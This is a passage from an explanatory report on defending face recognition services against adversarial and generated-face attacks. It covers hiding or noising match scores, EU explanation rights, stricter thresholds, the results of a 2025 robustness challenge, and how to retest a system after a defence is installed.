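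Adding random noise to the scores makes them less useful to the attacker. But if the service draws new noise each time, the attacker can repeat each comparison and average the results. Averaging 25 repetitions reduces the noise to a fifth. The service should therefore give the same answer whenever someone submits the same two pictures. Kim and colleagues warn that noise may make the system less accurate. An operator can avoid that by using the exact score to make the decision and adding noise only to the reported score.

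A service can reveal even less by returning only "match" or "no match", without a score. In the tests on Amazon's service at the 0.8 threshold, the attack without scores almost never worked on FairFace, but it succeeded for nearly half the women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Hiding the scores doesn't stop images made to fool the attacker's own model from also fooling the service, and other attacks can use the yes-or-no answers if the service allows enough of them.

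### Does EU law require scores?

The texts of the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, don't support a general objection to hiding scores. Kim and colleagues say that hiding scores may violate both laws because they give people a right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles an affected person to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't mention scores. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions made with the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the deployer must provide the explanation. The biometric part of that list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity, so many banks' identity checks may fall outside this right.

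Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The explanation a person receives about such a decision must let them understand and challenge it. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles, not disclosing the algorithm.

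Credit scoring differs from face matching, and a rejected customer might still be entitled to learn his own score after the decision. But neither right obviously obliges a vendor to return a precise score for every pair of pictures a customer submits, including 100 generated faces.

### A stricter threshold and its price

Raising the threshold of an existing model makes it reject many more genuine users, so Kim and colleagues trained a prototype to operate at a higher threshold. Ordinary face recognition training requires a margin between a photograph and its correct identity. The prototype also requires a margin from every wrong identity, and it compares two random halves of the embedding separately so that a few entries can't dominate the score. Its threshold is around 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for the open models in the study.

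On two of those models, between 96.7% and 100% of the generated faces matched their targets. On the prototype, between 2.5% and 15.5% did, depending on the attribute, a drop of more than 80 points in every case. The higher threshold only partly explains this drop. With 100 directions and 512 entries, the nearest suitable face should typically score 0.44, which would still pass the threshold of 0.4. But the attacker has to build that face with his own model, which lowers its score on the target model, and a loss of more than 0.04 would make it fail.

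The comparison covers only attack images, so an operator would also need to know the prototype's false non-match rate. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much that rate matters. They attacked four models trained on pixel noise and a fifth with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes, all at a false match rate of one in 1,000 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. PGD and TRADES are two methods of adversarial training.

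| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack success with scores | Attack success without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% |
| PGD, CosFace | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% |
| Guaranteed model | 84.0% | 76–91% | 12–39% |

The first four models reject between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs, so attack success alone makes them look better than they are. The zeros are also slightly misleading, because an attacker does better against these models by ignoring the scores. The fifth model is usable but vulnerable. Its guarantee limits the effect of small changes to a photograph, but this attack generates an entirely new face.

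### The 2025 robustness challenge

Researchers usually test their own defences, so a competition with secret test images is valuable. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes one held at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The organisers gave participants training images from ten attacks and tested the entries on 44,000 dodging and 220,000 impersonation images made with a surrogate model. The test used four attacks: two kinds of optimised noise, a grid of black lines over the face, and a crude corruption of the pixel values. One of the noise attacks, PI-FGSM, was also among the ten used for training, although the organisers call all four unseen.

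In the first part of the challenge, the entries had to distinguish altered pictures from unaltered ones.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Unaltered pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab's winning entry was trained to identify each of the ten training attacks, and it added up its scores for them to decide whether a picture had been attacked. It would still wrongly flag about 350 of every 10,000 genuine pictures. Most of the differences between entries came from the grid-of-lines attack, which participants had not seen before.

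In the second part, the entries had to recognise faces despite the attack. The winner, Team-Roma, used FaceNet and blurred every picture first.

| Attack on the winning entry | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM noise | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| PI-FGSM noise | 40.6% | 19.8% |
| Grid of black lines | 71.1% | Not tested |
| Corrupted pixel values | 81.8% | Not tested |

Blurring worked well against one kind of noise but poorly against large visible changes. A more elaborate system that restored the picture with a neural network came second. The only entry that used adversarial training came last, but this was hardly a fair test of the method, because the entry already had a 39% error rate on unaltered faces.

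None of the four attacks produces a natural-looking face, and an officer would notice the black lines at once. The challenge is useful here mainly as a warning about defences tuned to known attacks, because blurring, the winning defence, barely affects BoundStyle.

### How to test again

After installing a defence, the assessor needs four sets of results.

| Test | Images | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
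| Old attack | The images from the first assessment | Protection from attackers who don't adapt |
| New attack | Images optimised against the defended system | Protection from attackers who know the defence |
| Unseen attack | Types that nobody used to build or tune the defence | Whether the protection extends to other attacks |
| Honest users | New, unaltered photographs | Extra rejections and delays |

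Before running any attack, the assessor should set the threshold to give the same false match rate the operator used before. Keeping the old threshold after retraining can be a serious mistake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the guaranteed model needed a threshold of 0.231 for one false match in 1,000, while one of the TRADES models needed 0.918. At 0.785, that TRADES model matched 17% of pairs of different people. If only a filter has changed, the old threshold may still be right, but the assessor has to check it on unaltered pairs. Nobody should adjust the threshold after seeing the attack results, since an operator facing a real attacker can't do that.

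The new attack has to go through every part of the defence, including any purifier or detector. If the purifier adds random noise, the attack should optimise its average result over many runs, as attackers do for changing camera angles. The assessor should try several methods and count a face as vulnerable if any of them succeeds, because an attacker needs only one that works. If an attack that uses the defended system's scores does worse than one that ignores them, as happened with the adversarially trained models, the test has underestimated what an attacker with scores could do.

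Unseen attacks for a model trained with StyleAT could include makeup, printed glasses and a generated face of a different person. A passport office should also test morphs. The assessor should report the results for each attack separately, as with held-out models.

The old and new systems should be tested on the same people, so that the assessor can count changes person by person. Suppose the old system fails to match 80 of 400 altered faces and the new one fails to match 60. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference could be due to chance. But if the new system matches 30 faces that the old one missed, and misses only ten that the old one matched, the improvement is clear.

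Measuring errors on honest users takes a much larger test, because those errors are rarer. On VGG-Face, StyleAT lowered RepVGG's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 100% to 99.4%, a difference of one pair in 156. If that loss were real, about 60 more travellers in every 10,000 at a gate would be sent to an officer. Detecting a rise in false non-matches from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 genuine comparisons with each system, or fewer if both systems compare the same photographs. The assessor should also break the results down by age, sex and ethnic background, and measure how much time the defence adds to each check.
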